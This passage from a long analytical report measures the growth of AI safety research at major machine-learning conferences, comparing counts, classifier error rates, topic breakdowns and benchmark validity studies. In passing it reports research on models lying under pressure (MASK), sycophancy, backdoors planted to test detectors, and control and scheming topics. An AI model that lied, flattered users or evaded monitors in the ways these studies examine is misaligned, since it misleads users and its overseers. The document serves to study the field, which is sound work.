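| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
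| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, while their share of accepted papers rose 25-fold. The number grew faster than the share because the conferences accepted about 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026.

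The 111-fold figure also compares two conferences in 2026 with three in 2019, because the researchers finished before NeurIPS 2026. The three conferences have had similar safety shares. If 8.3% of the 7,896 papers at this year's NeurIPS are also about safety, they would add about 660 papers and bring the total to about 184 times the 2019 figure. The share would stay at 8.3%, which is a good reason to prefer it to the raw count.

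The model identified only nine safety papers in 2019, a very small number to measure growth from. If it had identified 12, the share would have risen 19-fold, and if six, 38-fold. The more recent figures are more reliable. The share rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026, and nearly tripled in 2024 alone.

### Limits of the count

The researchers published their code, their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each safety paper, so anyone can check individual decisions. But their write-up gives no error rate, and they acknowledge that the boundary between safety and the neighboring classes is fuzzy. The model also had to choose a single class for each paper. As a result, a paper on whether language models state their confidence accurately could easily be classed under truthfulness and reliability instead of safety, although accurate confidence was on Hendrycks's 2021 list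 of safety problems.

An abstract mostly shows how authors describe their work. If a team says its method makes chatbots safer, when it would once have said more useful, the count goes up without any change in the research. The researchers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it too.

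The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints that never reached a conference, company reports and forum posts. These exclusions make sense for testing whether the wider field has taken up the subject, but they make the table a poor guide to how much safety research exists.

The figures also exclude rejected papers, so they cannot show whether researchers submitted more safety papers or reviewers became more willing to accept them. Both probably happened to some extent, and separating the two effects would require counting safety submissions as well as acceptances. The conferences' overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so the rise in safety papers did not come from a general lowering of standards.

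### Responsible AI at the same conferences

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* searched for responsible-AI keywords in papers from six conferences: the main three (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), AAAI, FAccT, and AIES, which specializes in the ethics and social effects of AI. It found 329 papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. In 2025 such papers made up 8.0% of all papers at NeurIPS, 7.7% at ICML and 7.6% at ICLR, and the report describes this share as flat since 2019.

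The report's breakdown of responsible AI papers doesn't show a shift from fairness, privacy and transparency to security and safety. Papers on security and safety rose from 162 in 2019 to 641 in 2025, about fourfold, while the total number of papers at the three main conferences rose about 4.5-fold. If the other three conferences grew at a similar rate, the share of papers on security and safety did not increase.

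The most likely explanation is that the two counts differ greatly in what they treat as safety research in 2019. The AI Index found 162 papers on security and safety that year, and the language model found nine. The three extra conferences account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Much of the research on security and safety in 2019 concerned adversarial examples for image classifiers. This work clearly fits the AI Index's category, but a model used to identify papers on frontier systems and misalignment could reasonably have put most of it in another category.

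This matters for judging the campaigns because adversarial robustness was the first of the Center for AI Safety's four areas. If the center's definition had added, say, 100 papers to the nine in 2019, safety's share that year would have been 4%, and a rise to 8.3% would be a doubling instead of a 25-fold increase. The wider definition would also add papers in 2026, so growth by the center's definition might be somewhat more than a doubling, but it would still be far less than 25-fold.

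The number of security and safety papers in the AI Index fell slightly from 285 in 2022 to 276 in 2023, then nearly doubled to 521 in 2024, the same year the narrower count jumped.

The keyword search identified only 67% of the 2025 papers at FAccT, and 55% of those at AIES, as responsible AI. Nearly all papers at these conferences ought to qualify, so the search probably misses a third or more of the relevant papers there. It may miss a larger share at the main conferences, where authors have less reason to use the vocabulary of responsible AI. Keywords that worked in 2019 may also overlook newer terms such as "jailbreak", so a flat share of responsible AI papers could partly reflect an outdated keyword list.

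Some of the report's other figures are also odd. The number of responsible-AI papers with American authors fell by exactly half, from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers the reversal sharp but consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. A change this fast may also partly reflect how authors' affiliations are recorded.

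### Georgetown's estimates for the whole literature

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory has tried to measure safety research everywhere, including journals, preprints and small conferences, using a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, with the yearly number rising by 312% over that period. But AI research as a whole also grew quickly, and safety still made up only about 2% of it. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

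A year earlier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had reported about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, growth of 315%, and the same 2% share. ETO's Research Almanac, a periodically updated online reference, now covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese author. The American articles are 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 altogether. American output grew by 66% over those years, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%.

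These editions are not very consistent with each other. American authors had about 40% of the articles in the first, 30% in the second and 21% in the third, although each period overlaps with the one before it by five years. The counts were around 12,000, then 13,500, then 11,829. The third edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, a year with more American safety research, so the count should have risen. ETO probably changed its data, or how it matches authors to countries, between editions, so subtracting one edition's total from another's is a risky way to measure growth.

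An earlier Georgetown study used citations instead of a classifier. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, started from a map of science that groups papers by which others they cite. They went through it in four steps:

1. They chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of specifying it by hand).
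2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and discarded those that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction. Thirteen were left.
4. They read a random sample of abstracts from each of these and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

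The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, equal to about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mostly of AI papers. Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research. The largest of the eight clusters, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples.

Using citations let them find safety papers that contained none of their keywords, but it also brought in irrelevant papers. Based on their estimates of each cluster's relevance, about 12,700 of the 15,197 papers were relevant. They must also have missed many relevant papers in clusters they rejected or never examined, and nobody knows whether these outnumber the roughly 2,500 irrelevant papers they included.

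The results also show that little of this research was connected to the people who used the name "AI safety". Much of the reward-learning work came from robotics, where researchers wanted robots to copy human demonstrations or respond to individual users, and Toner and Acharya thought it an awkward fit. The general literature on AI risk, including *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers. They judged 41% of the cluster relevant but left it out of the total because it was not mainly technical research on any of their three topics.

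### Why the figures disagree

| Count | Where it looked | Years | Growth in yearly papers | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model count, AI safety | Three main conferences | 2019–2026 | 111-fold | 0.3%, rising to 8.3% |
| AI Index, responsible AI | Six conferences | 2019–2025 | 4.6-fold | About 8% at the main three, flat |
| AI Index, security and safety | Six conferences | 2019–2025 | 4.0-fold | Not given |
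| ETO, AI safety | All fields, English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | 4.1-fold | About 2% |
| Toner and Acharya, three safety topics | Clusters of papers linked by citations | Up to about 2021 | Not given | Under 1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes explainability, unwanted bias and robustness to noisy data. It would cover both a hospital's study of why its diagnostic model works worse on images from a new scanner and a method for making a lending model less biased. The language-model count would probably classify the first as reliability and the second as fairness.

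ETO's definition is broad but excludes some work the campaigns promoted. It normally leaves out research agendas, so "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" probably would not count. Most work on using machine learning to detect network intruders, which the Center for AI Safety includes under systemic safety, probably would not count either. The definition also excludes most research on privacy, one of the four subjects in the AI Index.

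The choice of literature matters almost as much. Most of ETO's articles appeared outside the three main conferences, in journals and at meetings where researchers apply existing methods to medicine, engineering or business. Safety can make up 8% of papers at the main conferences and 2% of all AI research if it is more popular at the top of the field than elsewhere. The two figures also describe different years. ETO's published estimate stops in 2023, when the narrower conference count was still 1.5%, and most of the rise came afterwards.

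The global estimates may also miss research published in Chinese. ETO's safety figures exclude articles published only in Chinese, and its database lacks many Chinese journals, according to its *Documentation*. In 2022 Toner and Acharya repeated some searches with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters, which suggests they had not overlooked a large separate literature in Chinese. But this check was informal, and Chinese safety research has grown a great deal since. The main conferences publish in English, so their counts do not have this problem.

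New articles also take time to reach ETO's sources, so each edition's data for the most recent year are incomplete and its growth figures are probably a little too low.

Counts that use similar definitions can produce similar results. In Roytburg and Miller's data, papers that matched safety keywords made up about 3.4% of all papers from 2020 to 2025. The language-model count gives 3.2% for the three main conferences over the same years. Some of this agreement is luck, because the two counts covered different sets of conferences.

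### Errors in the classifiers

ETO is the only one of these groups to publish detailed error rates. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles, labeled each as safety research or not, and used them to develop and test a classifier. On the test articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1%, meaning that about 73 of every 100 articles it labeled as safety research were labeled correctly. Its recall was 79.8%, meaning that it found about 80 of every 100 safety articles.

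The two kinds of error partly cancel out. With these rates, the 45,000 articles would include about 32,900 correct ones, and these would be 79.8% of the true total:

45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,200

An error of under 10% would be quite good for a subject this hard to define. But the correction works only if precision is the same across the whole literature as in the test, and it is probably lower. ETO drew some of the test articles from safety conferences and workshops, so the test set almost certainly contained a higher proportion of real safety papers than AI research in general. The general literature has many more irrelevant papers that the classifier could mislabel as safety research.

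People also disagree on some of the right answers. Two Georgetown researchers who independently marked the same 256 articles gave the same answer for 75% of them. A classifier trained on one person's decisions would seem much less accurate if another person graded it.

Errors like these distort the measured share most when a category is rare. Suppose that a conference has 10,000 papers and that 1% of them, or 100, are about safety. A classifier that finds 90% of the safety papers and wrongly labels 2% of the others as safety would list 90 real safety papers and 198 false ones, for a total of 288. The measured share would be 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure, and more than two thirds of the listed papers would not be about safety.

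Now suppose the true share rises to 8% and the classifier stays the same.

| True share | Real safety papers found | Papers wrongly included | Measured total | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 288 | 2.9% |
| 8% | 720 | 184 | 904 | 9.0% |

Safety research has grown eightfold, but the measured share has only tripled. A steady rate of false positives therefore makes a small field look larger than it is and its growth look slower. In general, if *p* is the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the proportion of other papers that the classifier wrongly includes, then

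measured share = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, the second term can easily be larger than the first.

A constant rate of false positives cannot explain the growth in the language model's count of safety papers. The model labeled only nine of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false-positive rate that year was at most 0.33%. At that rate, no more than about 40 of the 999 papers it labeled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes.

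The error rate may not have been constant, because far more papers now fall close to the boundary of safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 preprints on training language models with human feedback from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, and concluded that the technique had stopped being a safety topic. Many authors still call such work "alignment", and a language model that reads only the abstract could easily mistake it for safety research.

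Much of the growth would remain even if none of the papers on alignment training belonged in the count. There are 457 of them across all eight years. If all had appeared in 2026, removing them would still leave 542 safety papers for that year, or 4.5% of the total, more than 13 times the share in 2019.

Running a second classifier would be an easy way to check the first. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects safety research, has already used a different language model to tag the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Its developer says the model isn't perfect but catches most things. Comparing the two lists, and having several people read the papers on which they differ, would give a much better estimate of how many of the 744 papers counted as safety research in 2025 really are. Somebody would also have to read a sample of the 2019 papers that neither model picked, since the choice of definition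 matters most for that year.

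## Did publishing at conferences change the kind of safety research that gets done?

Most safety papers at the main conferences are on topics that researchers can study by testing existing models and scoring the results automatically. Publishing at conferences probably pushed the field toward these topics, but so did the arrival of chatbots, and the two effects are hard to separate. In the count of 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 61% were on interpretability, adversarial robustness or alignment training (training models to follow instructions and human preferences). *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar concentration in 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

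| Topic | Three main conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
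| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave) | 5 | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

The two counts are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same definitions. But Silva also repeated part of the work with a model from another family, which put 85% of the sampled papers in the same broad topic as before.

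### How the leading topic changed

At the three main conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. There were only 105 safety papers in those first three years, so the ranking depended on a few dozen papers. In Silva's count, interpretability already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, or 19 out of 34. That count probably differs mainly because Silva classed attacks on image classifiers as reliability research.

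By 2025, the number of safety papers in Silva's count had grown to about 417, but the share on interpretability had fallen to a third. The share on attacking, testing or constraining models, which includes red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training, had risen from 18% to 60%. Much of this shift would probably have happened under any publishing system, because chatbots had come into wide use.

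### Why some topics are rare

By Silva's figures, there were six papers on agent foundations, the theory of idealized agents, in 2020 and about eight in 2025, while safety papers as a whole increased 38-fold. The topic was prominent in early writing on AI risk, so it isn't rare because of its newness. Conferences accept theory, so a lack of experiments can't fully explain this either. Researchers in the area can publish on the Alignment Forum, and may see little reason to rewrite their work for reviewers who do not share their assumptions.

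Newness better explains the low counts for control and model organisms, which few people studied under those names before 2023. The counts also understate the work on both, because each paper was assigned only one topic. A study in which researchers plant a backdoor in a language model and then test a detector could easily be counted under monitoring or red-teaming instead of model organisms.

Some safety research never goes to a conference's main track. A reader of Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's blog posts appear only on the company's alignment site. Company researchers can build a reputation through such posts. Silva also left out the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities would often go.

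Neither count includes rejected papers. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so somebody could run the same classifier on them to see whether reviewers reject some topics unusually often. Without that check, the claim that reviewers keep these topics out is mostly guesswork.

### What a conference paper rewards

Reviewers have several papers to judge, and the easiest to assess are those that test a new method on a known benchmark and report a gain over existing methods. NeurIPS has usually limited the main text to eight or nine pages, which leaves little room to argue that the benchmark matters.

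Suppose two researchers study chatbots that flatter their users. One writes 1,000 test questions and shows that a new training method cuts flattery from 40% of answers to 25%, compared with 33% for the best existing method. The other argues that flattery could slowly ruin the judgment of a political leader who relies on a chatbot. The argument may matter more, but the test result is much easier for a reviewer to check.

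Silva found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems in real use. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities, whose absence was Silva's main concern. The 11% would have been higher if Silva had counted catastrophic risk as such a harm. A third of the ethics papers appeared at specialist ethics conferences, so the venue may explain part of the gap between the two fields.

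Silva also reports that only 28 safety papers (1.3%) addressed catastrophic risk. That figure is an undercount because it covers just four topics: control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Many researchers work on interpretability or oversight because of the same risks.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If conferences reward progress on benchmarks, it matters a great deal what the benchmarks measure. In "Safetywashing", Ren and colleagues tested how closely safety scores follow general capabilities:

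1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

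The table gives some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Oversight of answers about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to break the rules | −0.31 |
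| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capabilities score. The tests of general ability correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with the capabilities score at 0.8 is hardly a separate test. Training compute predicted safety scores about as well as the capabilities score did.

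Some of these results were awkward for the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had helped to create ETHICS, and the Center's technical course taught students to use the Brier score, which turned out to have a 0.96 correlation with accuracy across models. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that is right 95% of the time with 80% confidence scores 0.07, while a model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence scores 0.21, even though the second model is better calibrated. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

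A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because these had no well-established benchmarks. Their results therefore don't directly cover interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences.

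They also suggested three causes of safetywashing: famous safety researchers whose work gets labeled as safety by default, companies that want good publicity, and academics who want grants. They did not measure how common each cause is.

### The same study as a forum post

The study also appeared as a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The title refers to the observation that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat cleverer ones that do not. The post opens with advice to work on safety problems that larger models will not solve. The NeurIPS abstract begins with the correlation between benchmarks and model scale, then introduces the statistical method.

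The post gives a reason for urgency that the preprint's main text lacks. If AI systems take over AI research and progress suddenly accelerates, safety researchers may have only a little computing power, and they should not waste it on goals that amount to making models smarter. The post also says more plainly that the analysis covers benchmarks researchers try to improve on, not tests that warn of a dangerous ability.

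The post has no formulas or tables of correlations and refers readers to the paper for the method, so anyone who reads only the post has to take the main result on trust. The paper gives enough detail for another team to repeat the analysis with different models.

Forum commenters objected that more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, so a correlation could partly reflect safety work. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received particular safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on which models are sampled, and said that an earlier draft had put more emphasis on comparing models trained in similar ways. The co-author also posted a figure on this that the team had cut from the paper. The published paper still recommends rechecking benchmarks when training methods change, but the recommendation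 is easy to miss.

The authors prepared both versions themselves, so the differences show that they thought the two audiences needed different arguments, but not what reviewers made them change.

### Later tests of the benchmarks

Some of the same researchers tried to build a better benchmark. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge by asking a model the same question in two ways. A neutral prompt reveals what the model believes, and another pressures it to say something false. The model counts as lying only if it contradicts its belief, so an honest mistake does not hurt its honesty score. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (correlation of 0.87) but honesty fell (−0.60).

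Other researchers found problems that a low correlation with capabilities would not reveal. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety property, such as refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. They could predict how similar two benchmarks were better from whether a language model graded the answers than from what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. A safety benchmark can therefore look distinct from capabilities just because of how it is scored. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks may also mean that a property has several parts.

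Later results confirmed one of the earlier warnings about the bias benchmark BBQ. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

Benchmarks for AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them, including R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on a test of refusing harmful tasks, but it called 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks in their first seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when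 they had 18 (+0.02). This is a reason to be cautious about any correlation based on a few dozen models, including those in "Safetywashing".

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that the designers had already defined. Most reduced safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

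### Rigor against relevance

In *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, Corm bluntly criticizes academic incentives. After using Claude to catalog nearly 4,000 papers, Corm concluded that most were not substantive and that their authors were mainly "playing the university/academic game". This is an impression, since Corm was new to the field and did not measure how many papers were useful. Corm did find the catalog helpful for locating datasets, which are among the more reusable products of conference research.

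*you should go to ml conferences* guesses that conferences have two to three times as much relevant work on present-day systems as the forum LessWrong, but that a smaller proportion of conference material is useful. This guess about the total and Corm's view of the typical paper could both be right.

The gains in rigor are easier to document. Desai and colleagues could repeat part of the "Safetywashing" analysis with twice as many models because its claims were precise enough to test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, names "Safetywashing" as the study with the method most similar to its own. Much of the later criticism came from researchers outside the original safety community, including some at Michigan, Stanford and Microsoft, though one of Desai's co-authors had support from Coefficient Giving.

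Peer review deserves only part of the credit. Forum readers found a weakness in "Safetywashing" without the help of peer review, and later critics relied on public data and code as much as on reviewers' judgment. Acceptance at a conference also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good. *Frontier Lag* describes a review of 445 benchmarks from top conferences that made eight recommendations for ensuring that benchmarks measure what they claim to.

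Publishing at conferences mainly disadvantages research on questions that nobody yet knows how to measure. An established researcher can publish the measurable part of their work as a paper and argue about priorities on a forum, as Hendrycks and his colleagues did. A doctoral student gets credit only for the paper, so they have less reason to write about priorities. Some safety researchers have suggested a dedicated conference, where academics could publish work on these questions without forcing it into the usual form. But this might separate safety research from the machine learning researchers best placed to find its mistakes.

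## Did the campaigns cause the growth?

The campaigns probably did not cause most of the growth. They deserve a good deal of credit for the small field that existed by 2022, but the steep rise afterwards fits the spread of language models better than anything a funder or nonprofit did. This is a judgment based on timing, topics and authors. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares researchers the campaigns reached with similar researchers they did not.

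### Five explanations

Besides the campaigns, at least four things could have increased the number of safety papers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers could then study a popular system that often misbehaved. AI companies hired more safety researchers, and governments began to take an interest. Some authors may also have started to describe their usual work as safety research.

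| Explanation | When growth should come | Topics that should grow | Likely authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigns | Gradually from about 2016, then faster a few years after the programs of 2022 | Problems on the campaigns' lists, including unfashionable ones | People with safety funding, then their students and outsiders |
| Language models | About a year after ChatGPT | Jailbreaks, alignment training and other chatbot problems | Machine learning researchers in general |
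| Company hiring | As safety teams expand | Problems with commercial products | Company staff, and students who want to join them |
| Government attention | From 2024 | Dangerous capabilities, security | Government researchers and grant recipients |
| Relabeling | Whenever the label becomes useful | Older topics under new names | The same people as before |

### Timing

The share of safety papers at the three main conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, about when papers prompted by ChatGPT would have appeared. The ICLR 2023 deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release and the ICML 2023 deadline about two months after it, so 2024 was the first year in which authors at all three conferences had much time to react.

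Preprints appear before formal publication, and their numbers also rose earlier. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives 351 safety preprints for 2021, 427 for 2022, 890 for 2023, 2,191 for 2024 and 3,813 for 2025. Growth was 22% in 2022 and 108% in 2023.

The timing is consistent with the campaigns causing some of the growth, because 2022 was also the Center for AI Safety's busiest year for academic programs. Its NeurIPS workshop took place nine days after ChatGPT's release, so any lasting effect of the workshop would have appeared in the same years as ChatGPT's. But the programs were small. The conferences accepted 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023. Even if each of the 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars had led one of those papers, their papers would account for less than a quarter of the increase.

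Philanthropic funding also fell shortly before the number of papers rose sharply. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $46 million in 2023. The FTX Future Fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before it collapsed. Papers can appear years after a grant, so the money from 2021 may have paid for some of the work published in 2024, but that would not easily explain why the jump was so sudden.

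Government money came too late to explain much of the jump. Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes around the time of an international summit in November 2023, after the deadline for ICLR 2024. But the campaigns may have helped attract the governments' attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The statement probably also made the subject more respectable among academics, though nobody has measured how much.

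### Topics

Much of the growth was in topics related to chatbots. Preprints on training models with human feedback rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023 and 1,010 in 2024, according to figures in *A genealogy of AI safety*. Research on value clarification, which Hendrycks's 2021 list rated as highly neglected, did not grow in the same way. A campaign that steered researchers toward its own priorities should have led to more research on such problems.

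The growth of interpretability is harder to explain. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for it, yet preprints on the topic rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field's average, while scalable oversight and agent foundations were below average. These figures suggest that grants were a poor predictor of which topics researchers chose. But the $1 million leaves out general grants to labs and what companies spent on their own teams, so it greatly understates the money behind interpretability.

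Companies probably did more than funders to make interpretability popular. Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led much of the early work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Academics could build on that work without joining a company, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to the topic.

The companies' influence is difficult to separate from that of the campaigns. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. That year Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training agents from human comparisons, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to build ChatGPT. Safety advocates therefore contributed to the product that brought many outsiders to their subject.

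### Relabeling

Relabeling probably explains part of the rise, especially if it includes researchers who moved only slightly from their old topics. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. It defined safety broadly as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Fifteen percent of respondents said they were "very familiar" with safety, meaning they had worked on the topic. Yet the narrow count classified only 0.3% of that year's main-track papers as safety.

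People interested in safety may have been more likely to answer the survey, but that would hardly explain such a large gap. Many researchers evidently counted work as safety that a stricter definition would exclude. Someone who used to study attacks on image classifiers and now studies jailbreaks would look like a newcomer in the narrow count. Such changes of topic would also fit the flat share of responsible AI papers at the same conferences.

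This is still a real change in research. Researchers could not have been writing papers on jailbreaking chatbots under another name in 2019, because there were hardly any chatbots worth jailbreaking. In *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, Corm attributes the growth to language models being so opaque and complex that they offer an enormous number of new papers to write. If that is right, ordinary academic incentives would have brought many researchers to the subject once the models were available.

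### Who wrote and funded the papers?

The researchers who classified the 55,794 conference papers also looked for connections to the organized safety community. They searched the safety papers' first pages and acknowledgments for names from a list of organizations, training programs and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a verified connection.

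In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had an author from one of the organizations. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers with full text available did. The organizations published more papers every year, but everyone else's output grew much faster.

| Organization | Type | Papers | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | Funder | 120 | Thanked for funding |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Funder linked to effective altruism | 10 | Thanked for funding |
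| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit and funder | 8 | Thanked for funding |
| Google DeepMind | Company | 107 | At least one author |
| OpenAI | Company | 74 | At least one author |
| Anthropic | Company | 51 | At least one author |
| MATS | Training program | 48 | Led the paper |
| Mila | Academic institute in Montreal | 46 | Led the paper |

In the acknowledgments they checked, the researchers found Open Philanthropy named in 120 papers. That is a lot for one private funder, and 12 times as many as the next philanthropic funder on the list, but it is only about 5% of the total.

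The organized groups' share of papers would have fallen in much the same way whether the campaigns or other events caused the growth, so the decline does not prove that the campaigns failed. Hendrycks wanted thousands of outsiders to take up safety problems, and if the campaigns had persuaded them to, the organized groups would still have written a small part of the papers.

The institutions with the most safety articles are mostly leaders in AI generally. ETO found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most under its broad definition, with Tsinghua University fifth. Some people at these institutions had campaign funding, but the same institutions would probably rank near the top for AI publications overall. Growth was also much faster in China than in the United States, although the campaigns were less active there. This is only weak evidence against the campaigns having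 caused the growth, because all AI research in China was growing quickly.

### Removing the connected papers

Suppose that every paper with a tracked connection would not have existed without the organized safety community. If 150 of the 954 available papers had a connection, about 157 of all 999 safety papers in 2026 would have one:

999 × (150 ÷ 954) ≈ 157

Removing them leaves 842 safety papers:

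842 ÷ 11,979 ≈ 7.0%

Without the connected papers, the safety share would fall only from 8.3% to about 7.0%. The researchers estimated that they had missed around 10% of affiliations, and allowing for missed connections at that rate would lower the share to 6.9%. In 2019, removing the five connected papers would leave four, or 0.15% of that year's total. The remaining papers therefore grew faster than the field as a whole, although a ratio based on four papers is not very reliable.

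The calculation understates the campaigns' influence because it removes only papers with a visible connection. A former Open Philanthropy fellow may now supervise students whom Open Philanthropy has never funded. A student who tests ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may use WMDP, a benchmark the Center for AI Safety helped to build, and have no reason to thank the Center. Others may work on a problem that the 2021 list helped to define, even if they have never read it. The search could also miss acknowledgments late in a paper, such as thanks to a mentor in an appendix.

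Ahmed and colleagues make the strongest case for this wider influence in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that members of the safety community carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. This plausibly explains how the ideas spread, but it doesn't show how many papers would have appeared without them.

The calculation overstates the campaigns' influence in other ways. The list includes AI companies, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on as many as 232 of the 600 connected papers (nearly 40%), or fewer if some papers had authors from more than one of them. These companies needed safer products whether or not anyone was building an academic field. Mila is a large institute where many researchers do not work on safety, and the people who did the calculation admit that they credited Mila too generously as the lead organization.

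Some of the funded work would also have happened anyway. A compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which collects research on the safety of transformative AI, called Hendrycks's own papers "very borderline" for inclusion. The compiler thought the papers were high quality, but that such work would happen even if no researchers were motivated by transformative AI. If this is true of the best-known campaigner's papers, it must be true of many of the grant recipients' papers too.

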